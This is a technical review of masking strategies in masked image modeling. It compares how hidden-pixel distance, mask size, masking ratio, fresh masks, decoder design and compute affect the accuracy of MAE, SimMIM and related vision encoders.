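Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, proposed a measure called AvgDist, the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. If *H* is the set of hidden pixels, *V* the set of visible pixels and *p_i* the position of pixel *i*, then

$$\mathrm{AvgDist} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\,\min_{j\in V}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

Masks that hide the same share of an image can leave the hidden pixels at different distances from the nearest visible pixel. A checkerboard mask with squares 16 pixels wide hides half of the image. Away from the image border, each hidden square has a visible square on all four sides, so the 60 pixels around its edge are one pixel from a visible one and the four in the middle are eight pixels away. The average distance is 3.2 pixels. With squares 32 pixels wide, the average is 5.8 pixels. If the mask instead hides the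 whole left half of an image 224 pixels wide, the average is 56.5 pixels.

The checkerboard calculation also applies to a single hidden square in an otherwise complete image. If the square is *s* pixels wide, the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one is (*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)/(6*s*), which is 1.9 pixels for an 8-pixel square and 11.2 for a 64-pixel one. Large masks therefore produce long distances at any ratio, while small masks do so only at high ratios, when neighbouring squares merge into wide gaps.

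For random masks, a rough calculation gives these averages, in pixels:

| Width of hidden squares | 62.5% masked | 75% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 pixels | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| 32 pixels | 13 | 18 | 35 |
| 64 pixels | 26 | 35 | 70 |

The calculation assumes that the program hides each square independently. It also ignores the image border, which makes the true distances longer, especially for the widest squares. At 75% masking, doubling the width of the squares increases distance about as much as raising the ratio to 90%.

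### The SimMIM experiments

Xie and colleagues pre-trained a Swin Transformer, a relative of the Vision Transformer that merges patches into larger ones in its later layers. They pre-trained for 100 passes through ImageNet on images of 192 by 192 pixels, then fine-tuned each network on the labels. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning for some of their random masks. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

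| Mask unit size | 10% masked | 20% masked | 40% masked | 60% masked | 80% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | – | – | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| 8 pixels | – | – | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| 16 pixels | – | – | 82.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| 32 pixels | 82.7 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| 64 pixels | 82.6 | 82.6 | – | – | – |

With mask units of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, accuracy rose as the masking ratio increased to 80%. With 32-pixel units, it stayed between 82.7% and 83.0% from 10% to 70% masking, then fell to 82.4%. Masking 10% of the image in 32-pixel squares hides only about four of its 36 squares, yet the network trained this way did better than one trained with 80% of the image hidden in 8-pixel squares. This result is hard to explain if the share of the image hidden is what matters.

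Accuracy was highest when AvgDist was roughly 10 to 20 pixels. An AvgDist of about 15 pixels also worked well for species classification, object detection and scene segmentation. The researchers suggest that at short distances the network learns too many short-range connections, and that at long distances the task may be too hard to learn. The fall in accuracy for 32-pixel units fits this pattern, because their AvgDist at 80% masking is just over 20 pixels.

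However, these differences are small. Every result is between 81.9% and 83.0%, and the masking ratio matters least in the fine-tuning test. The 32-pixel units may also have done well partly because this network's last layers work with regions of that size.

The explanation for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. The 2021 paper suggests that large masks force the network to learn connections between fairly distant parts of the image, but the best networks in the 2022 attention study by Xie and colleagues attended to relatively nearby parts.

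### Random patches, grids and blocks

MAE's experiments also show how much the arrangement of the masks matters. The paper compares random masking with grid masking, which keeps one patch in every four at regular intervals, and block masking, which is taken from BEiT and removes large connected areas.

| Arrangement | Masking ratio | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 75% | 73.5 | 84.9 |
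| Regular grid | 75% | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Large blocks | 75% | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| Large blocks | 50% | 72.3 | 83.9 |

Pre-training lost almost all its benefit when the masks were blocks, even though the network still had to predict 75% of every image. Fine-tuned accuracy was only 0.3 points above the 82.5% that the same network reached from labels alone.

The table fits Xie and colleagues' claim that a moderate prediction distance is best. The average distance is about 5 pixels for the grid and 9 for random patches. For blocks it is far longer, since the SimMIM measurements put them close to random 64-pixel squares. Blocks still do worse than random patches, which refutes the simple version of the distance theory, in which longer is always better. Training loss was lowest for the grid and highest for blocks, so the grid task was probably too easy and the block task too hard. Hiding only 50% of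 the image in blocks shortens the distance, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The grid may also be at a disadvantage because the network trains on far less varied masks than with random sampling. Only four such grids exist, one for each position in a group of 2 by 2 patches.

### Larger mask units at the same ratio

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test in their Pixio experiments. They trained a ViT-Huge on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 13 million photographs, and hid patches singly or in groups of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4. The table lists their results with MAE's standard decoder, ordered by the estimated distances above. The encoder stays frozen in all three tests, and lower depth scores are better.

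| Unit hidden | Masking ratio | Estimated distance, pixels | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Indoor depth error | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 patch | 62.5% | 7 | 32.6 | 0.468 | 31.2 |
| 1 × 1 patch | 75% | 9 | 35.3 | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| 2 × 2 patches | 62.5% | 13 | 49.5 | 0.378 | 38.6 |
| 2 × 2 patches | 75% | 18 | 54.3 | 0.362 | 41.8 |
| 4 × 4 patches | 62.5% | 26 | 53.2 | 0.356 | 41.8 |
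| 4 × 4 patches | 75% | 35 | 43.3 | 0.373 | 42.7 |

At 75% masking, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 35.3% when patches were hidden singly, 54.3% when they were hidden in 2 by 2 groups, and 43.3% in 4 by 4 groups. At 62.5% masking, the 4 by 4 groups worked best of the three. The distance theory predicts this, because a lower masking ratio needs larger groups to reach the same distance. Hiding 62.5% of the image in large groups also beat hiding 75% in single patches on all three tests, by 18 points on ImageNet.

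The best distance depends on the task. Beyond 26 pixels, nearest-neighbour accuracy drops sharply and depth estimation gets slightly worse, but scene segmentation is still improving at 35. Yang and colleagues explain that smaller units encourage the network to capture fine spatial relationships, which matter for depth, while larger units encourage it to capture the broader context that segmentation needs. They attribute the poor results from groups of 8 by 8 patches to the hidden regions becoming unpredictable.

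The pattern is less regular with a deeper decoder. When the decoder had 32 blocks instead of eight, nearest-neighbour accuracy at 75% masking was 55.8% for single patches, 63.3% for 2 by 2 groups and 63.5% for 4 by 4 groups. The largest groups no longer scored lower than the 2 by 2 groups, and the gain from grouping shrank by more than half. At 62.5% masking, the 4 by 4 groups reached only 52.8%, over ten points below the result at 75%, even though their distance was shorter. A slightly narrower decoder scored 57.9% with the same mask. This much variation suggests that the smooth order in the table is partly due to chance, although 2 by 2 groups beat single patches at both ratios with every decoder tested.

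Kong and colleagues also varied the mask unit size at 75% masking. They kept the Vision Transformer's patch size at 8 pixels throughout, then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features.

| Mask unit size | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 62.6 | 49.2 | 13.4 | 19.4 | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| 16 pixels | 69.0 | 55.9 | 13.7 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 6.3 |
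| 32 pixels | 73.3 | 61.4 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 12.7 |

Larger masks helped on every test set, most of all on sketches. Increasing the mask size from 16 to 32 pixels added 4.4 points on ordinary photographs and 9.5 on sketches. When the same group varied the ratio, going from 50% to 75% masking added 7.3 points on photographs but only 2.9 on sketches. Mask size may therefore matter more than the ratio for recognising sketches, but this evidence is tentative because each setting was trained only once.

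This table contradicts the paper's text, which reports a significant fall in accuracy at 32 pixels. That description fits a second set of experiments in the appendix, where the network's patches grew along with the masks and accuracy was 62.6%, 67.4% and 55.5%. With 32-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has only 49 patches, and the network receives about 12 of them, so the fall at 32 pixels probably reflects the coarse patches more than the size of the masks.

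Hu, Debnath and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Long-Sequence Masked Autoencoders*, had introduced this separation of mask size from patch size because they wanted to train MAE on larger images, cut into 784 patches instead of 196, with 75% still hidden. When they hid the patches individually, a ViT-Base scored 50.5 on COCO boxes and 47.8 on ADE20K, no better than the standard MAE's 50.5 and 48.2, despite about four times the computation. Hiding them in 2-by-2 groups raised the scores to 51.7 and 50.8, but with 4-by-4 groups the scores began to fall.

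Their experiments also suggest that distance matters relative to the size of the image. They trained on images 224, 448 and 672 pixels wide, always cut into 784 patches, so a group of 2 by 2 patches was 16, 32 or 48 pixels wide. The COCO box score was 51.7 at all three sizes, and the ADE20K scores differed by at most 0.4 points. The best range in the SimMIM experiments, 10 to 20 pixels in a 192-pixel image, is about 5% to 10% of the image's width. With MAE's default mask, the distance averages about 4% of the width, slightly below that range, which may be why larger masking units have improved MAE so often.

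### Ratio and mask size in medical scans

If distance is what matters, a high ratio should help small masks much more than large ones. Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Image Modeling Advances 3D Medical Image Analysis*, tested many combinations of masking ratio and mask size on three-dimensional scans. They pre-trained networks with MAE and SimMIM, hiding cubes 16, 24 or 32 voxels wide (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel). They then fine-tuned the networks to outline 13 abdominal organs or the parts of a brain tumour.

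They used the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. The table shows how much the score changed, on a 100-point scale, when the masking ratio rose from 15% to 75%.

| Method and task | 16-voxel cubes | 24-voxel cubes | 32-voxel cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM, brain tumours | +2.6 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| SimMIM, organs | +1.1 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
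| MAE, brain tumours | +1.8 | +6.3 | +2.2 |
| MAE, organs | +0.3 | +7.7 | −0.2 |

The SimMIM results fit the prediction well. Heavier masking improved results with the smallest cubes but had no effect or made them worse with the largest. The best organ score with SimMIM, 74.7, came from hiding 15% of the scan in 32-voxel cubes. Chen and colleagues conclude that a high ratio matters more for small masks than for large ones.

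The MAE results give that conclusion little support. The gain on tumours was slightly larger with 32-voxel cubes than with 16-voxel ones. The big gains with 24-voxel cubes come from unusually low scores at 15% masking, which look more like failed runs than an effect of distance. The organ scores also come from only six validation scans, compared with 97 for the tumours.

### Same distance, different results

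Two of the encoders that Kong and colleagues trained give the clearest evidence that distance alone does not determine accuracy. Hiding 90% of an image in 16-pixel squares and hiding 75% in 32-pixel squares both give an average distance of about 18 pixels, but linear probing accuracy was 63.0% for the first encoder and 73.3% for the second. On sketches, the scores were 10.5% and 28.3%. The second encoder also used smaller patches, but reducing the patch size had made a much smaller difference when the mask size was held fixed.

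The likely reason is that the second mask leaves two and a half times as much of the image visible. A higher ratio increases the distance but removes context that the network needs for its predictions, while a larger mask unit increases the distance without reducing the amount of context. This would explain why accuracy falls after 75% in the ordinary sweeps even though 18 pixels is not too far to predict. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues raised the masking ratio from 75% to 93.75% on their larger images, the COCO box score fell from 51.7 to 50.0 and the ADE20K score from 50.8 to 48.2.

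Larger units have another effect that AvgDist does not measure. Hiding patches in groups of 2 by 2 also leaves them visible in groups of 2 by 2, so the encoder might receive a dog's whole eye instead of a corner of it. Yang and colleagues use larger units both for this richer local context and because the network can no longer copy from nearby patches. Their experiments change both factors at once, and scattering small visible patches between large hidden areas would help to separate them.

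The right distance also depends on what the network predicts. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes a method that predicts features from a network's hidden layers instead of pixels. It performed significantly worse with random masks like MAE's than with block masks, and larger blocks worked better. He and colleagues found the reverse for pixels. The paper attributes this to the high correlation between neighbouring patches' features, especially deep in the network. Two adjacent patches on a dog's back may have different pixels, but their deep features could be nearly the same, so a network that predicts features needs wider gaps to prevent copying.

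A method with short distances can also do well. In *Symmetric masking strategy enhances the performance of Masked Image Modeling*, Nguyen and Park (2024) used checkerboard masks with squares of 16 and 32 pixels, like those in the example above. Their distances of about 3 and 6 pixels are well below the best SimMIM range, yet their ViT-Base reached 84.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 83.8% for SimMIM and 83.3% for MAE in their comparison. The masks may not explain this result, because the method also trains a second network and adds a contrastive loss.

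### Choosing masks by content

AvgDist treats all hidden pixels alike, but a 15-pixel gap is easy to fill in a clear sky and difficult in a face. Many researchers have therefore tried to choose masks based on what the image shows. *Reinforcement Learning meets Masked Video Modeling* (2025) lists several such methods. SemMAE uses another pre-trained network to divide the image into meaningful parts. ADIOS trains a masking function to work against the encoder, and CL-MAE moves from easy masks to hard ones. AttnMask uses a teacher network's attention to choose what to hide from a student network.

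*MEDiC* (2026) describes a gradual version. Training starts with masks in a regular grid and moves towards masks based on the network's own attention. In epoch *k* of *K*, the weight on attention is

$$\alpha^{(k)} = \left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 2, for example, the weight would be only a quarter at the halfway point, so the attention maps can improve before they have much influence. The method groups nearby patches with similar attention patterns. A mask can then cover a coherent region, such as a dog's head, which the network cannot complete by extending a visible half.

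The case for guided masks seems strongest in medicine, where a lesion may take up a tiny part of a scan. *Co-distilled attention guided masked image modeling with noisy teacher for self-supervised learning* (2026) argues that random masks waste computation on irrelevant regions, and uses a teacher model's attention to place the masks instead. *Mask What Matters* (2025) argues much the same and guides the masks with text, so experts don't have to mark the important regions by hand.

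Masks can hide too much of the important regions, however. When Xie and colleagues hid an entire object from a trained SimMIM network, it filled the hole with background texture. The network still detected that something was there when they hid more than 90% of the object but left a few traces. A mask that reliably covers whole objects would therefore often require the network to reconstruct content that it cannot infer from the rest of the picture.

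*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that random masks worked better than masks aimed at meaningful regions, and gives a similar explanation, that random masks hide much of the informative content but rarely remove all of it. That experiment used reinforcement learning to train models that reason about images, so it is only indirect evidence about pre-training an encoder.

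Guided masks can also slow training. For audio, *Rethinking Masking Strategies for Masked Prediction-based Audio Self-supervised Learning* (2026) reports that one pass through the data took about 7 minutes with random masks and 35 with masks guided by the network's own estimate of where the objects are. On that hardware, guided masks would be worth using only if they beat random masks trained for five times as many passes.

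Yang and colleagues avoided guided masks partly because these masks may favour particular kinds of data, such as photographs with one central object. They tried simpler ways of varying the masks instead. Drawing each image's masking ratio at random from 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% gave no clear improvement, and neither did hiding or showing a few large rectangles. They also tried mixing unit sizes during training, because depth estimation and segmentation favoured different sizes, but one fixed size consistently did best.

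## How much of the gain comes from fresh masks, the architecture and saved compute

Some of the gain usually credited to MAE's high masking ratio could come from other features of the method. MAE draws a new mask each time it processes an image, its encoder gets no placeholders for hidden patches, and the shorter input makes training about three times faster. With the ratio fixed at 75%, fresh masks and the network design each change linear probing accuracy by more than ten points, although the design makes little difference after fine-tuning.

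### Fresh masks and fixed masks

If the same patches of a photograph are hidden on every pass, a network can gradually memorise them. Medina Moreira and colleagues measured how much harm this does by comparing static masking, which reuses one mask per image throughout training, with dynamic masking, which draws a new one each time.

In an experiment on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100), without random cropping or flipping, using one fixed mask per image raised top-five accuracy by 12 points over ordinary reconstruction. Fresh masks added about 18 points more, from 51.2% to 68.8%, and raised top-one accuracy from 25.3% to 40.0%. The gain from fresh masks may be slightly overstated, because the fixed-mask network's score comes from the end of training, when it had had the most time to memorise.

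The researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and gave each image *K* fixed masks, each hiding 62.5% of the patches. They varied *K* from 1 to 32. Accuracy generally rose with *K* towards the level reached with fresh masks. With few masks, training error kept falling after error on held-out images had stopped improving, as would be expected if the networks were memorising. The trend in accuracy also held when they compared all the networks after 125,000 training steps, so longer training does not explain it.

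Their spiked model gives a formula for this effect. When the shared feature is weak, the number of samples needed to start finding it, relative to the number needed with fresh masks, is

$$1 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)} - 1\right)$$

where *ρ* is the masking ratio. Doubling *K* halves the extra cost.

| Masking ratio | 1 mask per image | 2 masks | 10 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
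| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

In this model, reusing a single mask does about twice as much harm at 90% masking as at 75%. Heavy masking therefore depends more on fresh masks than moderate masking does, and if each image kept the same mask throughout training, the best ratio would probably be lower than MAE's. MAE draws hundreds of masks per image, which makes the extra harm negligible.

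The formula also fits a small experiment on text, in which Medina Moreira and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens. The average score over eight language tasks was 62.7 with one mask per sequence, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks. Earlier work on language models had found little benefit from fresh masks, but its baseline already used ten masks per sequence.

### Why random cropping hides the effect

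Most MAE training code crops each photograph at random before masking it. A static mask hides the same positions in every crop, but a position that falls on a dog's ear in one crop may fall on grass in the next, so the network still has to reconstruct different content.

When Medina Moreira and colleagues restored cropping and flipping in the ImageNet-100 experiment, the gap between static and dynamic masks narrowed substantially, mainly because the static network improved. On CIFAR-10, the static network nearly caught up at low masking ratios but stayed behind at high ones. Standard code includes cropping and flipping, so someone who used it to test fresh masks could easily conclude that fresh masks hardly matter.

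At suitable ratios, fresh masks alone did about as well in these experiments as fresh masks with cropping and flipping. With a larger network and longer training, cropping seems to add a benefit that fresh masks don't provide. In their original experiments, He and colleagues trained ViT-Large for 800 passes with fresh masks. Adding random cropping raised linear probing accuracy from 65.7% without any augmentation to 73.5%, and fine-tuned accuracy from 84.0% to 84.9%.

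### Several masks in the same training step

*Efficient Self-supervised Learning with Contextualized Target Representations for Vision, Speech and Language* (Baevski, Babu and colleagues, 2022) also uses several masks per image, but to save compute. In its method, data2vec 2.0, a teacher network processes the complete image and a student network predicts the teacher's features from a masked copy. Running the teacher takes a lot of compute, so the method reuses its output for several masked copies of the same image.

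With 64 images per training step, using 16 masks per image instead of 2 raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.6 points. The gain was smaller with more images per step. Both networks trained for 100,000 steps, so the one with 16 masks processed eight times as many masked images. The 4.6-point gain therefore reflects extra computation as well as a greater variety of masks.

The method is nevertheless efficient. A ViT-Base pre-trained with data2vec for about 3 hours reached 83.7% accuracy, while MAE took 50.7 hours on the same hardware to reach 83.6%. Data2vec made 20 passes over the images with eight masks per image, so it processed 160 masked copies of each image, compared with 1,600 for MAE. Part of the advantage comes from the prediction target. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5% when the student network predicted only raw pixels.

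### Placeholders and the decoder

Kaiming He and colleagues tested the network's design with the masking ratio fixed at 75%. They put mask tokens into the encoder in one experiment and changed the number of decoder blocks in another.

| Encoder input | Decoder blocks | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patches and mask tokens | 8 | 59.6 | 84.2 |
| Visible patches only | 1 | 65.5 | 84.8 |
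| Visible patches only | 2 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Visible patches only | 4 | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| Visible patches only | 8 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Visible patches only | 12 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

Removing the mask tokens from the encoder raised linear probing accuracy by 13.9 points. In the 2021 sweep of masking ratios, the best and worst ratios differed by 18.9 points. A network that hides 75% of the image but keeps mask tokens in the encoder is therefore only 5 points better than the worst network in that sweep.

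He and colleagues attribute the loss from putting mask tokens in the encoder to a mismatch between training and use. Three quarters of the encoder's input during pre-training consists of placeholders, which never appear when it later processes a complete image. If they are right, the loss should grow with the masking ratio, since at 15% masking only about one input in seven would be a placeholder. They tested this only at 75%, so it remains a guess. Fine-tuning recovers most of the loss, which may be why SimMIM can still do well with 80% of the image hidden, even though its encoder processes mask tokens.

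Decoder depth matters because a shallow decoder leaves part of the pixel reconstruction to the last encoder blocks, which makes their features less useful to a linear classifier. Fine-tuning can retrain those blocks, so depth barely affects fine-tuned accuracy. Decoder width has a similar but smaller effect. Linear probing accuracy rose from 69.1% with 128 numbers per token to 73.5% with 512, while fine-tuned accuracy stayed the same.

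These results make it risky to compare masking ratios across methods. MAE's lead over an earlier method under linear probing could come from its decoder or from leaving placeholders out of the encoder as plausibly as from its masking ratio.

### Where the speed-up comes from

MAE's encoder processes 49 patches instead of 196, a fourfold reduction. The training speedup may differ from fourfold because it depends on two factors, one that increases it and one that reduces it.

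Most of the work in a Transformer block grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so encoding a quarter of the tokens takes a quarter of that work. Attention compares every token with every other, so the comparisons fall to a sixteenth, but they are only about 3% of the total in ViT-Large at this image size. Encoding only the visible patches therefore takes about 24% of the computation of a full encoder pass.

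The decoder still has to process all 196 positions, which costs about 9 units. The total falls from 109 to 33, a factor of 3.3, which matches the figure He and colleagues report for the number of arithmetic operations. Measured time fell a little less:

| Encoder | Decoder blocks | Hours for 800 passes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large with mask tokens | 8 | 42.4 | |
| ViT-Large | 8 | 15.4 | 2.8 times |
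| ViT-Large | 1 | 11.6 | 3.7 times |
| ViT-Huge with mask tokens | 8 | 119.6 (estimated) | |
| ViT-Huge | 8 | 34.5 | 3.5 times |
| ViT-Huge | 1 | 29.3 | 4.1 times |

The speed-up is larger for ViT-Huge because the same decoder accounts for a smaller share of the total compute. The figures for the single-block decoder somewhat overstate the speed-up from masking, since some of the gain comes from shrinking the decoder.

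### Comparing ratios at equal compute

Kaiming He and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues all gave each masking ratio the same number of passes through the data, so in MAE lighter masking gets more computation. By the arithmetic above, a pass with ViT-Large takes about 1.75 times as much computation at 50% masking as at 75%, and about 0.56 times as much at 90%. The computation for 800 passes at 75% would be enough for about 460 passes at 50% or 1,430 at 90%.

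With equal compute, 75% masking should therefore beat lighter masking by a wider margin and 90% masking by a narrower one. We can roughly estimate how much the margins would change from the ViT-Base results of Dong and colleagues.

| Masking ratio | Fine-tuned accuracy | Estimated cost per pass, relative to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.80 | 1.46 |
| 75% | 81.97 | 1 |
| 90% | 81.20 | 0.74 |

The differences in compute are smaller here because MAE's decoder accounts for more than half of the computation when the encoder is a ViT-Base. Converting these differences into accuracy requires knowing how much accuracy improves with longer training. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *PR-MIM* that a ViT-Base with standard MAE pre-training reached 81.7% after 100 passes over the training data and 82.7% after 300, or about 0.6 points for each doubling of training length.

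At that rate, training the 75% network with as much computation as the 50% network would add about 0.3 points and increase its lead over that network from 0.17 to about 0.5. Training it with only as much computation as the 90% network would lower its score by about 0.3 points and reduce its lead over that network from 0.77 to about 0.5. So 75% would probably still come first, with 50% and 90% about equally far behind. This assumes that extra passes help equally at every ratio, which nobody has shown.

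The case for very heavy masking is stronger when computation is the main constraint. *OmniMAE* (2022) trained one network on both images and videos and hid 90% of each image, partly to save computation. Masking 75%, as MAE does, would have taken 1.8 to 2 times as many operations on images, depending on network size.

SimMIM's encoder processes mask tokens as well as visible patches, so it uses the same compute at every masking ratio. With masks 16 pixels wide, its accuracy still rose slightly as the ratio increased, so heavy masking can help a little even when it saves no compute.

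*Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) held computation equal, but for diffusion models, which generate images. At each masking ratio, it compared a network trained on masked images with a smaller network trained on complete ones, matching both the number of operations and the training time. At ratios up to 75%, the masked network scored better on at least two of three measures of image quality, and the final models masked no more than 75%. The agreement with MAE's 75% is probably a coincidence, because this experiment tested whether to save computation by masking or by shrinking the network, and it measured the quality of generated images, not of features.

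### Ratios drawn at random

MAE may not need a fixed ratio. Dong and colleagues got 82.00% when they drew new ratios at random between 60% and 90% during training, and 81.97% when they instead lowered the ratio steadily from 90% to 60%.

The 0.03-point difference between random ratios and a fixed 75% is 15 of the 50,000 validation images. Random ratios and 50% masking differ by 0.2 points, or 100 images. An accuracy near 82% has a standard error of about 0.17 points from the choice of test images alone, and training runs vary too. Only the drop from 75% to 90% masking, nearly 400 images, looks like a real difference. Dong and colleagues call their improvement on ImageNet marginal, and a similar attempt by Yang and colleagues with Pixio brought no clear gain.

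The range of ratios still matters. Drawing ratios from anywhere between 0% and 100% gave 81.02%, the lowest result of all and much worse than a fixed ratio of 50%, even though the average ratio was the same. The network probably learned little from the images that had almost nothing hidden or almost nothing visible.

Random masking ratios helped more on other data than on images. On measurements of gene activity in brain cells, they raised the average score over several prediction tasks to 0.697, from 0.667 with the best fixed ratio. Dong and colleagues suggest that the benefit on images was small because MAE trains for far longer and with augmentation, and because the varying number of visible patches made the training loss fluctuate.

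### Hiding many patches but predicting few

Wettig and colleagues separated the effect of hiding more text from the effect of predicting more of it. Two groups have since done the same for images by hiding 75% of the patches but computing the loss on only some of the hidden ones.

In *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders*, Fu, Lian and colleagues (2024) observed that mask tokens in MAE's decoder attend much more to visible patches than to one another, with average attention values of 1.42 and 0.39. They therefore built CrossMAE, in which mask tokens attend only to visible patches. This makes each prediction independent of the others, so CrossMAE can skip any of them.

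If the model predicts only a random subset of the masked patches, the expected loss stays the same, but each estimate of it is noisier. With a masking ratio *p* and a fraction *γ* of all patches predicted, the variance is *p*/*γ* times as large. For *p* = 75%, that is three times as large at *γ* = 25% and five times at *γ* = 15%.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test with MAE's ordinary decoder, but removed some of the mask tokens. Both groups used ViT-Base and reported ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning.

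| Share of all patches predicted | MAE, 100 passes (Li and colleagues) | CrossMAE, 400 passes (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (every hidden patch) | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 81.4 | – |
| 25% | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| 15% | – | 83.1 |
| 10% | 80.3 | – |

Predicting only a third of the hidden patches lowered MAE's score by 0.6 points and CrossMAE's by 0.1. Training length explains some of the difference, since MAE's drop shrank to 0.3 points after 800 passes through the data, which is consistent with noisier training steps being the problem. Fu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to compensate for the noise. When predicting 25% of all patches, CrossMAE took 6.3 minutes per pass, compared with 9.4 for MAE, and needed about half the memory.

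The drop in performance is larger on other tests. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base networks after 800 passes of pre-training, then measured robustness on four test sets and performance on scene segmentation and object detection. In the last row, the decoder predicts spread-out patches, and a very small convolution fills in the skipped ones from the decoder's output for neighboring patches. The ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error.

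| Patches predicted | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ADE20K | COCO boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden patches | 83.3 | 51.2 | 34.6 | 49.4 | 35.2 | 46.8 | 51.0 |
| A third of them | 83.0 | 51.9 | 32.9 | 49.4 | 36.0 | 45.5 | 50.2 |
| A third, the rest by convolution | 83.3 | 51.4 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

Predicting fewer patches made the network worse on corrupted images and on ImageNet-A, but not on renditions or sketches. The 1.7-point drop on ImageNet-A amounts to about 130 images. A second masked method, MFF, showed the same pattern, with a 1.6-point drop on ImageNet-A and small gains on renditions and sketches, so the result is probably not due to chance. The lightweight convolution reversed most of the decline, which suggests that the network benefits from a target at every hidden position even when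 the extra predictions are crude.

Increasing the masking ratio from 25% to 75% triples the number of predictions, and in Kong and colleagues' experiments it raised the COCO box score by 7.3 points. When Li and colleagues tripled the predictions but kept 75% of the image hidden, the score rose by only 0.8 points. They fine-tuned for longer, which tends to shrink such differences, but most of the benefit of a higher ratio probably comes from hiding more of the image from the encoder rather than from making more predictions.

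### Masking combined with contrastive learning

The best ratio also depends on what else the network has to learn. *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations* (Mishra, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) combined MAE's loss with that of SimCLR, a contrastive method. The paper's own method, CAN, hides patches in both altered views of each image, adds noise to the visible patches and has the decoder predict that noise.

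Mishra and colleagues pre-trained ViT-Base at a range of masking ratios. SimCLR's accuracy fell as the ratio rose, so masking by itself was not a useful augmentation. CAN did best with some masking, but far less than MAE's 75%. They explain this as a compromise between the contrastive loss, which works best when most of the image is visible, and the reconstruction loss, which becomes too easy with very light masking.

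SimCLR's decline under masking is good evidence that hiding patches helps mainly because the network has to predict them. A contrastive network loses the same information without the benefit of learning to predict it. CAN's lower optimal masking ratio also suggests that 75% suits a loss that relies on pixel prediction alone, and that a second source of information about whole images reduces the need for such heavy masking.

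Mishra and colleagues still masked 50% in their main experiments, more than was optimal for CAN's accuracy, because the saved computation justified the small loss. With ViT-Large, SimCLR on complete views needed 70% more operations than CAN. After 800 passes over ImageNet, CAN's ViT-Large reached 76.2% accuracy under linear probing, compared with 73.5% for MAE and 73.9% for SimCLR. After fine-tuning, CAN reached 84.7%, slightly below MAE's 84.9%.

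CAN also did better than both on nearly all the tests of distribution shift, which included ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The researchers used ViT-Large networks pre-trained on 300 million web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The results show that a network can match or exceed MAE's robustness with half of each image visible. They do not show that 50% masking is more robust than 75%, because CAN differs from MAE in its losses as well as its ratio.
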